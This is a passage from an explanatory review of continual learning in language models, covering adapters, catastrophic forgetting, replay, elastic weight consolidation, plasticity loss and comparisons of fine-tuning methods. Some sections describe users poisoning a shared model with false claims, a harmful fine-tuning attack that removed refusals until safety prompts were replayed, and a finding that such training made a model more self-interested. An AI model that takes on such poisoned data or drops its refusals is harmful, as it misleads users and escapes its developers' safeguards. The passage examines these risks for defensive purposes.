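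Repeated learning was harder. Liu and colleagues taught a model with 8 billion weights six batches of facts in turn, replaying earlier material as they went. Every earlier batch ended at 92.8% or more of the score it had when first learned, but retaining old facts reduced the model's plasticity, or ability to learn new ones. Scores on new batches fell over the sequence, from 0.76 to 0.38 in one run and from 0.82 to 0.45 in another.

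Each update also uses up part of the room. In tests of the smaller models, which had 1.7 billion weights, each further batch typically left 78–85% of the remaining room. Eventually the operator has to round the updated weights into a new 4-bit file, which makes fresh room but also creates a new version to certify. This step lowered scores on a set of general benchmarks by an average of 0.8 points.

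Liu and colleagues present their case as a chain of eight claims, but they leave open the last one, that an operator can repeat this renewal without limit. Over nine renewals in one sequence, the scales grew by a third and showed no sign of levelling off.

A more basic difficulty is that people use the updated model, not the unchanged file. Liu and colleagues say that tests of the released model don't carry over to the updated one. A model could keep every weight in its cell and still, in principle, learn to stop refusing harmful requests. The method does preserve an exact baseline to return to, but so does an ordinary LoRA adapter kept in a separate file. The reason to prefer cells is that confining an update to them reduced the damage to the model's other abilities in all 16 runs where a comparison was possible, which helps with forgetting more than with certification.

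### What users could teach a shared model

So far, the developer has chosen the training data. If one shared model learned from its conversations, each user would choose a little of that data. A hundred accounts could tell the model that a rival's product is unsafe, and it might repeat the claim to the next customer who asked. Abuse filters would remove the crudest attempts, but they couldn't detect a plausible false fact, such as the wrong date for a company's financial year-end.

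Alssum and colleagues tested a crude attack by replacing a tenth of the maths problems with harmful requests and harmful answers. The attack succeeded 76.7% of the time without the stored safety prompts and 2.3% of the time with them. Even when the harmful share was 30%, the success rate against the protected model was only 4.8%. Replay is therefore a good defence for behaviour that the developer has examples of, but it offers no protection against falsehoods on subjects for which the developer never thought to store examples. Harmful training data can also affect behaviour outside its own subject. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that fine-tuning on harmful advice made a model more self-interested in general and readier to comply with harmful requests.

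Privacy is a problem even if every user is honest. Training a shared model on one user's conversation makes its contents more likely to appear in replies to other users. If the accountant mentions that the firm plans to buy a competitor, another user who asks about that competitor might get a hint of the plan. The firm couldn't simply have the remark deleted afterwards, as it could with a saved note, because the information would be spread over many weights. Many business customers don't allow such training anyway. An independent profile of OpenAI's model, also titled *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that OpenAI doesn't train on data sent through its API unless the customer opts in.

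### A separate adapter for each user

Giving each user their own weights would keep one person's falsehoods and secrets from reaching other users. Full copies would be far too expensive, but LoRA adapters would not. At rank 16, twice the rank in the earlier example, an adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 table has 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 weights, or 0.8% of the table's 16.8 million.

A model with 8 billion weights at two bytes each fills 16 gigabytes. If each user's adapters add 0.8% to that, they take up about 125 megabytes. Adapters for a million users would need 125 terabytes, which a large company can afford, compared with 16,000 terabytes for a million full copies.

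Running the adapters is harder. When users share a model, a processor can load the weights once and use them to answer many people at the same time. With personal adapters, it can still share the main calculation, but it has to do the extra part separately for each user's adapter. A processor with 80 gigabytes of memory could hold the 8-billion-weight model and about 500 adapters, with no space left for the conversations. The system would have to fetch any other user's adapter from storage first. *In-Cell Learning* has a similar problem. Its update files are only 0.1 to 0.4 gigabytes for models of around 30 billion weights, but Liu and colleagues have not yet found a way to run an updated model as efficiently as the original 4-bit one.

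Personal adapters also make the testing problem worse, because a million users would mean a million slightly different models. The maths training that undid LLaMA2-7B's refusals used an adapter half the rank of this one, so a small adapter is not necessarily safe.

Adapters also fit badly with periodic retraining. An adapter is a correction to one set of weights, so it no longer fits when the developer replaces them. The company would have to retrain every user's adapter, which means keeping the conversations used to train them. At the pace of the Gemini Flash releases, that would have happened twice in six weeks. A written note such as "the firm closes its books in June" works with the new model immediately.

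## Why writing new knowledge into a model damages the old

A few gradient steps can put "the firm closes its books in June" into a model's weights. Doing this without disturbing anything else is harder, because the same weights also affect other predictions. Catastrophic forgetting happens because the gradient for the new example gives the direction that most improves that one answer, regardless of how the change affects other predictions.

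*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) describes facts in a model as distributed but partly localizable, which some editing methods exploit. One such method, ROME, finds the layer where the model looks up a fact and changes a table of weights there so that the lookup returns a new answer. But the model also uses that table to look up other facts, and nothing in ROME's calculation protects them.

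### Two weights and two tasks

Take a model with two weights, whose output is w1x1 + w2x2. Its loss is half the squared error. In task A the input is (1, 1) and the correct output is 2. If both weights start at 0, each gradient step raises them equally, and training ends with both weights at 1.

In task B the input is (1, 0) and the correct output is 0, but the model outputs 1. Since x2 is 0, w2 doesn't affect the output, and its gradient is zero. Training therefore lowers only w1, until the weights are (0, 1). The model now outputs 0 on task B, as it should, but on task A it outputs 1 instead of 2.

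The tasks don't conflict, because the weights (0, 2) solve both. Reaching those weights would have required w2 to rise as w1 fell, but nothing in task B's data pushed w2 up.

The damage depends on how much the inputs overlap. With learning rate η, one step on task B changes the answer to task A by

−η × (error on B) × (x_A · x_B)

where x_A · x_B is 1 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 1. If task A's input had been (0, 1), the product would have been 0 and task A would have been safe.

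In a large network, forgetting depends on how the gradients for old and new data overlap. To a first approximation, a small step on new data changes the old loss by −η(g_A · g_B), where η is the learning rate and g_A and g_B are the gradients for old and new data. The old loss therefore rises when the gradients oppose each other. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) tested this on questions that language models could already answer. Among the questions whose gradients opposed those of the new facts, forgetting was concentrated in the third with the strongest opposition.

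Better internal representations might reduce the overlap. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) examines the hypothesis that forgetting is partly a side effect of poor representations, and not intrinsic to gradient descent. The example is consistent with this, because training on B would not have affected A if earlier layers had coded the two inputs as (0, 1) and (1, 0). But a model that shared nothing between firms couldn't apply what it knew about one to another.

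### Replaying the old data

The most direct remedy is to train on task A's example alongside task B's, which researchers call replay. Task B's gradient lowers w1 as before, but once the answer to A drops below 2, task A's gradient raises both weights. With a learning rate of 0.5, the weights go from (1, 1) to (0.5, 1), then (0.5, 1.25), then (0.375, 1.375), and they settle at (0, 2), the only point where both gradients are zero.

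Replay also works in language models, as in the earlier example of stored safety prompts that helped preserve refusals. In an experiment cited by Hou and colleagues, Ibrahim and others trained models with 405 million and 10 billion weights on new text. They mixed in a small amount of the original training text and raised the learning rate again at the start. The models learned the new text with almost no loss on the old.

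A developer who doesn't have the original data can have the model write a substitute. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, do this as follows:

1. They freeze a copy of the model before the new training begins.
2. They give the copy only the marker that opens a document, and it generates text resembling its training data.
3. They train the model on the new data, with a penalty if its probabilities on the generated text move away from the frozen copy's.

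The loss is

loss on new data + λ × KL(old probabilities ‖ new probabilities)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they separate. This is distillation with the model's earlier self as the teacher.

The researchers taught Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about a billion weights, to write code in the hardware language Verilog. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered its scores on general knowledge, and adding the penalty prevented almost all of that loss. The penalty worked as well with text the model had generated itself as with real text from another model's training data. In a separate test on maths, a LoRA adapter learned less than full fine-tuning and also forgot more.

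Replay can't add capacity to a model that is already full. Marek and colleagues trained a tiny model with 6 million weights on about 17,000 tokens per weight of mostly English text. Even with replay, it could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English. A model trained on 20 tokens per weight could learn Spanish without that loss. Companies train some small models on as many as 60,000 tokens per weight to make them cheap to run, and those models may have little capacity left.

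Self-generated text is also a poor way to protect a rare fact. If the model learned on Monday that one firm closes its books in June, a random sample of its writing would probably never mention that firm. The system would have to store Monday's correction and replay it deliberately. That takes few resources for one user, but the system would still depend on saved notes.

### Elastic weight consolidation

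Long before his Davos interview, Hassabis was one of the DeepMind researchers who proposed elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a method that protects old knowledge without storing old data. Their 2016 paper, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues), called the lack of algorithms for continual learning "a key barrier to the development of artificial general intelligence". They considered replay impractical for large numbers of tasks because the stored data would grow with every task.

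EWC attaches each weight to its old value with a kind of spring, which is stiffer for weights that mattered more to the old task. While training on task B, it minimizes

loss on B + (λ/2) × Σ F_i (θ_i − θ_A,i)²

θ_i is a weight's current value, θ_A,i is its value after training on task A, and λ sets how much the old task counts. F_i measures the weight's importance to task A. It is the weight's entry on the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, and it estimates how sharply task A's loss curves upward when only that weight changes.

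In the two-weight example, F is 1 for both weights. With λ = 1, the quantity to minimize is

½w1² + ½(w1 − 1)² + ½(w2 − 1)²

The last term holds w2 at 1. The first two pull w1 towards 0 and 1 with equal force, so it stops halfway, and EWC solves neither task:

| Training | Weights | Answer to A (should be 2) | Answer to B (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task A only | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Then task B alone | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
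| Then task B with replay of A | (0, 2) | 2 | 0 |
| Then task B with EWC, λ = 1 | (0.5, 1) | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Changing λ doesn't reduce the total error. The error is 1/(1 + λ) on task A and λ/(1 + λ) on task B, and these always add up to 1, so raising λ only moves error from A to B.

EWC fails here because it penalizes changes to each weight separately. Lowering w1 by 1 or raising w2 by 1 would spoil task A on its own, so EWC penalizes both changes, even though together they cancel out and leave A's answer at 2. The full Fisher matrix includes terms for such combinations. With it, the penalty becomes ½(change in w1 + change in w2)², which is zero at (0, 2), so training reaches the right answer. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) gives this full form and notes that researchers often use only the diagonal in practice. For a model with 4 billion weights,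 the full matrix would be too large to use, with 16 billion billion entries.

The diagonal can be a much worse approximation in a real network than in the two-weight example. *Continual Learning through Control Minimization* (2026) compared the two matrices in a trained network, using a similarity score that is 1 when they are proportional. The score was about 0.09, compared with 0.71 in the example.

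EWC nevertheless did well in its first tests. Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained networks to recognize handwritten digits, scrambling the pixels in a different fixed pattern for each task. With ordinary training, the networks lost their accuracy on earlier patterns. Holding all weights equally close to their old values left too little freedom to learn new patterns. With EWC, the networks learned many patterns in sequence with only a modest rise in errors. A 2025 replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues, published under the same title, also found much less forgetting, though the networks learned new tasks slightly less well.

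On sets of ten Atari games, where human-level play on every game would score 10, ordinary training stayed below 1. EWC learned several games but did not match ten separate networks. It also had help from a short-term replay buffer and a few reserved weights for each game. When the researchers randomly changed weights in ways that the Fisher estimate implied were harmless, performance still suffered. They concluded that the method was overconfident about which weights were unimportant.

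EWC is still a standard comparison in continual learning studies, according to van de Ven's *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (2025). *Fishers for Free?* (2025) restricts its EWC experiments to sequences of distinct, identified tasks because the method performs poorly in other settings. This makes EWC less suited to a chat assistant, which gets no signal of where one task ends and the next begins.

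### Losing the ability to learn

A network can also lose plasticity, the ability to learn new things, which is a separate problem from forgetting. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained networks on a long series of image classification tasks, such as telling cats from houses and then stop signs from school buses. They tested the networks on each task right after training on it, so forgetting couldn't affect the score. The networks got up to 88% right on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as a simple linear model, or worse.

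Inside the networks, many units had become almost inactive or had come to duplicate one another. A new network starts with random weights, which give training a wide variety of units to build on, and long training had used up that variety. The team, which includes the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton, therefore devised continual backpropagation, which keeps adding new random units:

1. It takes an ordinary gradient step.
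2. It updates a usefulness score for each unit, a running average of the size of the unit's output times the total size of its outgoing weights.
3. Every so often, it picks the least useful unit in a layer and replaces its incoming weights with random ones.
4. It sets that unit's outgoing weights to zero, so the new unit can't disturb the output at first, and protects it from replacement for a while.

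In one experiment, continual backpropagation replaced about one unit in a layer of 512 every 200 updates while the network learned 100 categories of image, five at a time. With ordinary training, the network ended up 5% less accurate than one trained from scratch, and continual backpropagation removed that deficit. A penalty on large weights also helped in several tests.

Larger language models lose plasticity later. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models with 5 million to 314 million weights on eight languages in rotation, with 5 billion tokens each time. They regularly made a copy, trained it on Vietnamese and measured how fast it learned. At first, experience with other languages helped. Eventually every model began to learn Vietnamese more slowly, at a point that roughly followed

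T = 0.000013 × P^0.83

where T is the number of 5-billion-token stretches and P is the number of weights, not counting those that represent the vocabulary. Doubling the model delays the decline by about 77%.

For a model with a billion weights, the formula predicts a decline after about 1.8 trillion tokens. This prediction is an extrapolation, and the measured effect was small enough for differences between languages to obscure it. The decline would matter most to a developer who kept training one model for years. An accountant who exchanges 10,000 tokens a day with an assistant would need 180 million working days to get there. Protecting old knowledge can reduce plasticity much sooner, as in the In-Cell Learning experiments described earlier.

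Sutton also thinks that forgetting is "totally curable", as he said in Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. He proposes combining continual backpropagation with a separate, learned step size for each weight, so that most weights hardly move when a new example arrives. Khurram Javed, his co-founder at the start-up Oak Lab, said that they couldn't simply apply this to an existing model and would have to train a new one from scratch, so that it learned how to learn along with everything else.

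The published experiments on continual backpropagation don't show that it cures forgetting. They measured plasticity, and in the 100-category test the networks kept training on the old categories. Separate step sizes wouldn't fix the two-weight example either, because task B's gradient for w2 is zero, so no step size would change w2. A network trained this way from the start might arrange its knowledge so that such cases are rare, but Sutton said only that the company hopes to achieve this in the next couple of years.

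### Twenty invented facts, one at a time

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (July 2026), O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues tested how well Qwen3-4B, a current open model with 4 billion weights, retains a series of facts written into those weights. They invented facts it could not already know, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. For each fact, they trained a new LoRA adapter and merged it into the weights before moving on to the next, without replaying earlier facts.

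The study compared two kinds of training data. The repeated statements used the same sentence many times in two formats. The varied examples used 24 different texts, including rewordings, questions with answers, consequences in a particular situation, and contrasts with common beliefs.

The test questions were new to the model. Some asked for the fact itself, while others required the model to use it, such as working out whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen (it would melt). Strict grading required the right conclusion, while lenient grading also accepted an answer that stated the relevant fact without properly answering the question.

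The two kinds of data gave different results even when the model was trained on a single fact. With repeated statements, lenient scores were 26 to 28 percentage points above strict ones, so the model could often recite a fact it couldn't use. With varied examples, the gap was only 3 or 4 points. Training eight times as long on the repeated statement didn't consistently improve results on questions that required using the fact.

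After twenty facts, the researchers went back to the first nineteen and graded strictly:

| Training for every fact | Correct answers about earlier facts |
|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 1% |
| Distillation on the teacher's answers | 13% |
| Distillation on the student's answers, forward KL | 27% |
| Distillation on the student's answers, reverse KL | 31% |
| Varied examples | 46% |

In the distillation runs, the teacher was a copy of the current model, and only the teacher had the new fact in its prompt. Forward KL weights the differences between teacher and student by the teacher's probabilities, and reverse KL weights them by the student's probabilities. Retention was better when the student trained on its own answers. All three versions did worse than direct training on varied examples, even though they used the same varied prompts. With a second set of invented facts, training on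 repeated statements gave 2.9% and training on varied examples gave 36.8%.

One might suppose that varied examples simply store a fact more firmly. To check, O'Neill and colleagues wrote one fact into the model, followed by ten others, and varied the training data for the first fact and for the later ones independently. They did this with 24 different first facts. The table gives strict accuracy on the first fact at the end:

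| | Later facts: repeated statements | Later facts: varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| First fact: repeated statements | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| First fact: varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Retention of the first fact depended almost entirely on how the model was trained on the later ones. Using varied examples for the later facts raised retention by an average of 37.6 points, while doing so for the first fact had no clear effect. So a user can't protect one correction by teaching it thoroughly if the next is trained by repeating a single sentence.

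The researchers also tried to keep the updates from interfering with one another by using O-LoRA, which adds a penalty that pushes each new adapter's input directions closer to orthogonal (at right angles) to those of earlier adapters. In the two-weight example, moving at right angles to task A's input would lead straight from (1, 1) to (0, 2). In Qwen3-4B, the penalty reduced the overlap between adapters from 0.0076 to 0.0029, on a scale where 1 means identical, but accuracy on questions that required using earlier facts rose only from 44.4% to 46.7%. The adapters barely overlapped to begin with, so overlap probably wasn't the main cause of the forgetting.

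Even the best method damaged the model. After it was taught twenty facts with varied examples, its average score on a small set of maths, general knowledge and formatting questions fell from 81.0% to 62.3%. Putting these facts in the prompt was much more reliable than training them into the weights. With the matching fact in its prompt, the same damaged model answered 77.4% of the questions that required using a fact, compared with about 46% from its weights alone.

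The experiment used only twenty facts, far fewer than a person learns in a job, and only models from the Qwen3 family. The retention results come from the 4-billion-weight version, which is far smaller than a leading commercial model. Most of the facts also contradicted ordinary knowledge, which may make them harder to learn than a fact like the date a firm's financial year ends. Repeated statements moved the weights further than varied examples did, and larger changes tend to cause more forgetting, which could explain the advantage of varied examples. The experiment did not include replay, so it does not show that replay would have failed.

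### Forgotten facts that remain in the weights

A model that fails to answer questions about a fact may still retain some of what it learned. O'Neill and colleagues examined 54 cases from the repeated-statement runs in which the model, after training on the twenty facts, failed every question about an earlier one. They measured the log-probability it gave to a sentence stating that fact. In the typical case, 69% of the increase from the original training remained.

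An example with log-probabilities shows how both can be true. Suppose training raised a sentence's log-probability from −20 to −2, and later training left 69% of that increase, putting it at −7.6. The sentence would be about 250,000 times as likely as before the model learned the fact, but 270 times less likely than just afterwards, so the model could easily give another answer. In 69% of the wrong answers in these cases, the model gave content from a fact it had learned later. The researchers tested only one sentence per fact and didn't show that anyone could recover the lost answers.

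Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) did recover some forgotten facts in a different model. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, they trained a network on invented biographies and then on new people only. When the new answers all came from one part of the possible range, recall of some old facts collapsed and then partly returned, although the network never saw those facts again. Recall later declined again, more slowly, and that loss lasted.

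They think this happens because facts of the same kind share part of their internal representation. "The hometown of Anna is" and "the hometown of Ben is" differ only in the name. Training on new people therefore pushes all the old representations in the same direction, towards the new answers. The old facts are still distinct from one another, but the model now favours the new answers over the old ones. Once the network has learned the new people individually, this common push hinders it, and further training partly reverses the push. Meanwhile, small changes specific to each fact accumulate and cause the lasting loss.

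The team then tested OLMo 2 1B, a language model with about a billion weights, on facts it could already recall. For each table of weights, they found the single direction that accounted for most of the change during fine-tuning and subtracted it. This restored most of the old facts that fine-tuning had hidden, whereas subtracting a random direction of the same size did nothing. Removing the main direction also weakened recall of the new facts, but when the edited and unedited models were equally accurate on new facts, the edited model recalled more old ones.

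Ordinary classification tasks can show a similar pattern. In *A Step Towards Forgetting*, Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson (2026) taught three small language models to label film reviews as positive or negative, and then to sort news stories by topic. In all 18 runs, the models became less likely to give either of the old labels. Three runs of one model ended with no correct answers on the reviews, but those runs were right 63%, 78% and 81% of the time when the researchers allowed only the two old labels.

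Training doesn't always bring hidden facts back. OLMo's recall recovered when the new facts were about invented people with random employers and hometowns, but not when they were about real products and their makers. Palit and colleagues attribute this to the patterns in real facts: knowing that a product is a car helps the model guess a carmaker, so the common push stays useful and training never reverses it. If they are right, the patterns that help a model learn new facts quickly can also keep old ones hidden.

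## Methods that update the weights, compared on the same tests

How much a model forgets depends on the training method as well as the data. Methods differ in the source of the answers the model trains on and in how the training program scores them.

### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the basic form of fine-tuning described earlier, in which a person or another model writes the answers. It works even if the model being trained would never have produced those answers itself, but the model also learns to imitate their length and style.

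Reinforcement learning instead scores several of the model's own answers. In a widely used version, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the training program calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average score from that answer's score. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

If one of eight answers is "June", which scores 1, and the other seven are "December", which score 0, the average score is 0.125. "June" gets an advantage of 0.875 and each "December" gets −0.125.

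Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, point out two weaknesses. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so when a long answer contains one mistake, the advantages don't show where it is. And if all the answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. A model that answers "June" 12% of the time, as in the earlier toy example, will get all eight attempts wrong about 36% of the time.

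### Why training on a model's own answers does less damage

Reinforcement learning usually causes less forgetting than SFT. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used each method to train dozens of copies of a model with 3 billion weights on maths, science questions or tool use, then tested them on unrelated benchmarks. When both methods reached the same accuracy on the new task, the copies trained by reinforcement learning had lost almost none of their earlier ability, while the SFT copies had lost much more, especially after maths training.

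To find out why, the researchers used a small network that had learned to recognize items of clothing and handwritten digits. They trained it further on the digits alone, counting any even digit as a correct answer for a picture of an even digit, so the network could assign many different sets of probabilities to the possible answers and still be perfectly accurate. They used KL divergence to measure how far its answers on the new task had moved from its original ones. A curve based on that distance explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, whichever training method they used. Changes in the weights predicted forgetting much less well. Even the Fisher-weighted change, which elastic weight consolidation penalizes, explained only 58%.

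Training a model on its own answers changes it less because the training starts from answers the model is already likely to give. Suppose a picture shows a 4, and the original network assigns probabilities of 60% to 4, 20% to 6 and 20% to 7. Reinforcement learning rewards 4 and 6 equally, so the network can become perfectly accurate by dropping 7 and scaling the others up to 75% and 25%. The divergence of the new probabilities from the old is then ln(1/0.8), or 0.22. If the SFT labels always give 6, the network has to move all its probability there to become equally accurate, and the divergence is ln(1/0.2), or 1.61, about seven times as large.

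Two further experiments support this explanation. Training only on the model's own correct answers preserved earlier abilities about as well as GRPO, which also penalizes wrong ones, so the benefit comes from using the model's own answers. When SFT used the set of correct labels closest to the model's original probabilities, it caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. SFT is therefore not destructive in itself, but its labels are usually far from the model's own outputs.

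In the language models, the same kind of curve explained 71% of the variation. Shenfeld and colleagues don't know why a larger divergence on the new task disrupts old knowledge, or whether the pattern holds for the largest models. The pattern is also less useful for teaching a model new facts. If a model gives the right answer a probability of one in a million, making it always answer that question correctly requires a divergence of at least ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8, whichever method the developer uses.

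### Self-distillation

Reinforcement learning needs a score for each answer, which developers often don't have. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) introduced self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), which needs only examples of good answers. As in the earlier example of distillation, the teacher and student start as copies of one model, but the teacher's weights then become a slowly updated average of the student's. Only the teacher has the example in its context window. The student generates an answer, and at each token training moves its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

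The method relies on in-context learning to produce a good teacher. On a test of choosing the right software tool, the base model solved 42% of the problems by itself and all of them with an example in its context window. The teacher was about half as far from the base model, in KL divergence, as a model trained by SFT on the same examples.

To test new facts, the researchers used Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, after the model's training data ended. The indirect questions asked, for instance, which countries had needed humanitarian aid that year:

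| Method | Every detail right | Indirect questions right |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the text of the articles | 9% | 7% |
| SFT on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| SDFT | 89% | 98% |
| No training, with the right article in the window | 91% | 100% |

These results look much better than distillation's in the twenty-fact experiment described earlier, where training directly on varied examples worked best. But here the model learned all the articles in one round of training, so the table shows how well it acquired the facts, not whether it would retain them after later updates. In the retention test, which used three skills, the model trained with SDFT learned each skill while keeping the others, whereas with SFT each skill declined as soon as training on the next began.

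SDFT can also preserve a model's way of reasoning. When the researchers trained a reasoning model on medical questions with only short answers to learn from, SFT shortened its reasoning and cut its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%, while SDFT raised its accuracy to 43.7%.

SDFT takes about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and four times as long. It did worse than SFT in a model with 3 billion weights, which was too weak at in-context learning to be a good teacher, but beat SFT by four points at 7 billion weights and seven at 14 billion. Some forgetting remained. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) supports the general idea with a theoretical model that treats reasoning as a path through a graph. In this model, self-distillation changes only a few points on the graph, while SFT drives the probability of old correct paths towards zero where they conflict with the new task. However, *iSDFT*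 (2026) notes that SDFT treats the teacher's probabilities as the complete target, which favours plasticity over retention.

Hübotter and colleagues apply self-distillation to reinforcement learning. In their method, self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), the model first attempts a problem and gets feedback, such as an error message from a program it wrote. The teacher is the same model with the feedback in its context window. It doesn't write a new answer but recalculates the probability of each token in the old one. A token's advantage is

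log(teacher's probability ÷ student's probability)

Suppose the student gives December 88% and June 12%, and the feedback is that this firm closes its books in June. If the teacher then gives December 5% and June 95%, the advantage is −2.9 for December and +2.1 for June. Training can therefore raise the probability of "June" even if the student answered "December" in every attempt, which GRPO could not do.

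On competitive programming problems, SDPO raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, from 27.9% to 48.8%, while GRPO raised it to 41.2%. The model's average score on other tests fell by 1.1 points with SDPO and 1.7 with GRPO. As with SDFT, the gains depend on the model. Hübotter and colleagues found that SDPO did worse than GRPO on a model with 1.5 billion weights.

### Compressed context and updates for a single input

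A developer can also train something smaller than the model. As a model reads, it stores intermediate results for every token, called keys and values, which it consults when it processes later tokens. For a long document this store, the KV cache, can take up tens of gigabytes. Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025), in *Cartridges*, replace it with a much smaller trained one:

1. They freeze the model and create a short cache, the cartridge, whose numbers they can train.
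2. The model writes questions and answers about sections of the document.
3. The training program adjusts the cartridge until the model with the cartridge gives nearly the same probabilities as the model with the text itself in its window.
4. When someone asks about the document, the software loads the cartridge instead of the text.

Cartridges matched the quality of having the full text in the context window while using 38.6 times less memory. An easier method, training the cartridge to predict the document word by word, let the model recite the text perfectly but made it poor at answering other questions about it. A firm could keep one cartridge for its accounts and another for the tax code and load both. But the model's weights don't change, so without the cartridge it would still answer "December".

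In-place test-time training, by Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, does change some weights, but only while the model is processing an input. It updates one table W in selected layers after each chunk of text:

new W = old W + η V̂ᵀZ

η is a learning rate, Z holds what the layer computed for the tokens in the chunk, and V̂ holds information about the tokens that followed them. After the model reads "the firm closes its books in June", a later "closes its books in" produces a result in W that leans towards "June". The method improved a 4-billion-weight model's performance on texts of up to 128,000 tokens. Feng and colleagues present it as a step towards continual learning, though what they tested was the use of long texts.

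### Eight methods on one model

In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, the Berkeley group compared these six methods with two that only rewrite text, GEPA and ACE. Nearly all the experiments used Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off. SFT, SDFT, GRPO and SDPO trained on 500 examples per stage, in about 16 updates, without replaying earlier data.

The SDFT and SDPO scores need careful interpretation because of the versions tested. In SDFT, the teacher was the model from the end of the previous stage, so training also pulled the student back towards its earlier answers. For SDPO, the paper cites Hübotter and colleagues and classes the method as self-distillation. Elsewhere it calls SDPO "sequential DPO" and describes training on pairs of answers, one with a high score and one with a low score. DPO, or direct preference optimization, makes the better answer of a pair more probable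 relative to the worse one. Unlike the method Hübotter and colleagues proposed, it needs no teacher that has read the feedback. Both of the more detailed descriptions point to DPO, so the paper's SDPO scores are weak evidence about the Hübotter method.

Cartridges and in-place test-time training had an advantage in the comparison because they trained at each stage on the material from all stages so far, while the other methods trained only on the new stage's material.

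GEPA's score on the second domain, company finances, rose by almost 40 points, then lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage that followed. ACE followed the same pattern, but less sharply. SDFT was the only method to finish at or above the untrained model's level in all three domains. Scores for Cartridges and in-place test-time training mostly stayed flat or declined.

Some of GEPA's loss may come from wrong answer formats rather than lost knowledge. Each domain required its own format, and an answer in the wrong one scored zero, so a prompt rewritten for biology could sharply lower the finance score by specifying the wrong format.

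**Changed facts.** For the monthly Wikipedia changes, the group scored each method on 50 changed facts and 50 unchanged ones. GEPA learned the most changes, scoring 0.18 out of 1 on the first month's and 0.24 on the third's, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT did worse. Its score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15, and it didn't learn the changed ones well. GRPO did best among the methods that train the model's weights. It averaged 1.6 points above the untrained model on changed facts, with a gain of 6.2 points in the second month, and did not lose unchanged facts.

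A gain of 6.2 points on 50 questions is about three more correct answers, which is weak evidence for ranking the methods. The data were also noisy because many Wikipedia edits only reformat a page. In an appendix, the group removed such edits and gave partial credit for partly correct answers. The model trained with SDFT then retained the unchanged facts but still failed to learn the changed ones. GRPO and SDPO both scored about 0.22 on changes from the final month, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model.

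In the cleaner test, self-distillation was still slow to replace outdated facts, but it no longer appeared to corrupt other facts. The slowness may come from the group's use of the previous month's model as the teacher. Unless that model has the change in its context window, it still favours the old answer and trains the student to give it. The original SDFT, which gives its teacher the new information, learned the 2025 disasters well. Reinforcement learning updated facts better than self-distillation in both versions of the test, though even the best method got most of them wrong.

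Cartridges preserved unchanged facts well, but the group had deliberately included articles about those facts in its training text.

In the test on companies' annual reports, the untrained model predicted the direction of the share price correctly about half the time. GRPO's accuracy fell on both past and future years. Share prices often move for reasons unrelated to the report, and GRPO then rewards guesses that were right by chance. GEPA and ACE also did worse on future years. GEPA's prompt had filled with generic advice about analysing companies.

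SDFT's accuracy stayed near 50% on past years and rose to about 62% on future years. But the series ends in 2020, so the 62% score can only come from that year's 50 test reports, and random guessing would score at least that high about 6% of the time. Cartridges were steadier, at 55–58% on both past and future years. SFT stayed near chance, perhaps because the group had to train it at a tenth of SDFT's learning rate to stop the model from collapsing.

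**Agent tasks.** The group tried only ACE and SFT on chains of actions in a copy of Gmail, with a different model for each:

| Model and method | Success on chains of three steps |
|---|---|
| Qwen 32B, no learning | 32.4% |
| Qwen 32B with ACE | 46.5% |
| Qwen 8B, no learning | 0% |
| Qwen 8B with SFT | 40.0% |

Both methods helped at every chain length, but success declined as chains grew longer. With SFT, the smaller model completed 60% of single steps and 6.7% of ten-step chains. It had learned from the successful runs of larger models, not from its own experience, so its result provides little evidence about learning on the job. ACE learned from the agent's own runs, but the group did not hold back any chains to test it on.

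The Berkeley group presents its results as evidence about which kinds of update suit which kinds of change, not as a ranking. Even that evidence is provisional, because the group tested one small model on small test sets. The contrast between the Wikipedia and share price tests is the most informative result because it has a plausible cause, which is that GRPO can reliably reward a correct answer about a fact but not one about a share price.

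### Learning from use: CLaaS

In all these experiments, researchers prepared the training data and decided when each stage began. Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026), in *CLaaS*, tried to let a model learn while it was working. Their system, whose name is short for "continual learning as a service", runs two processes at the same time:

- One process answers requests with the current model. It stores each conversation and its score in a replay buffer.
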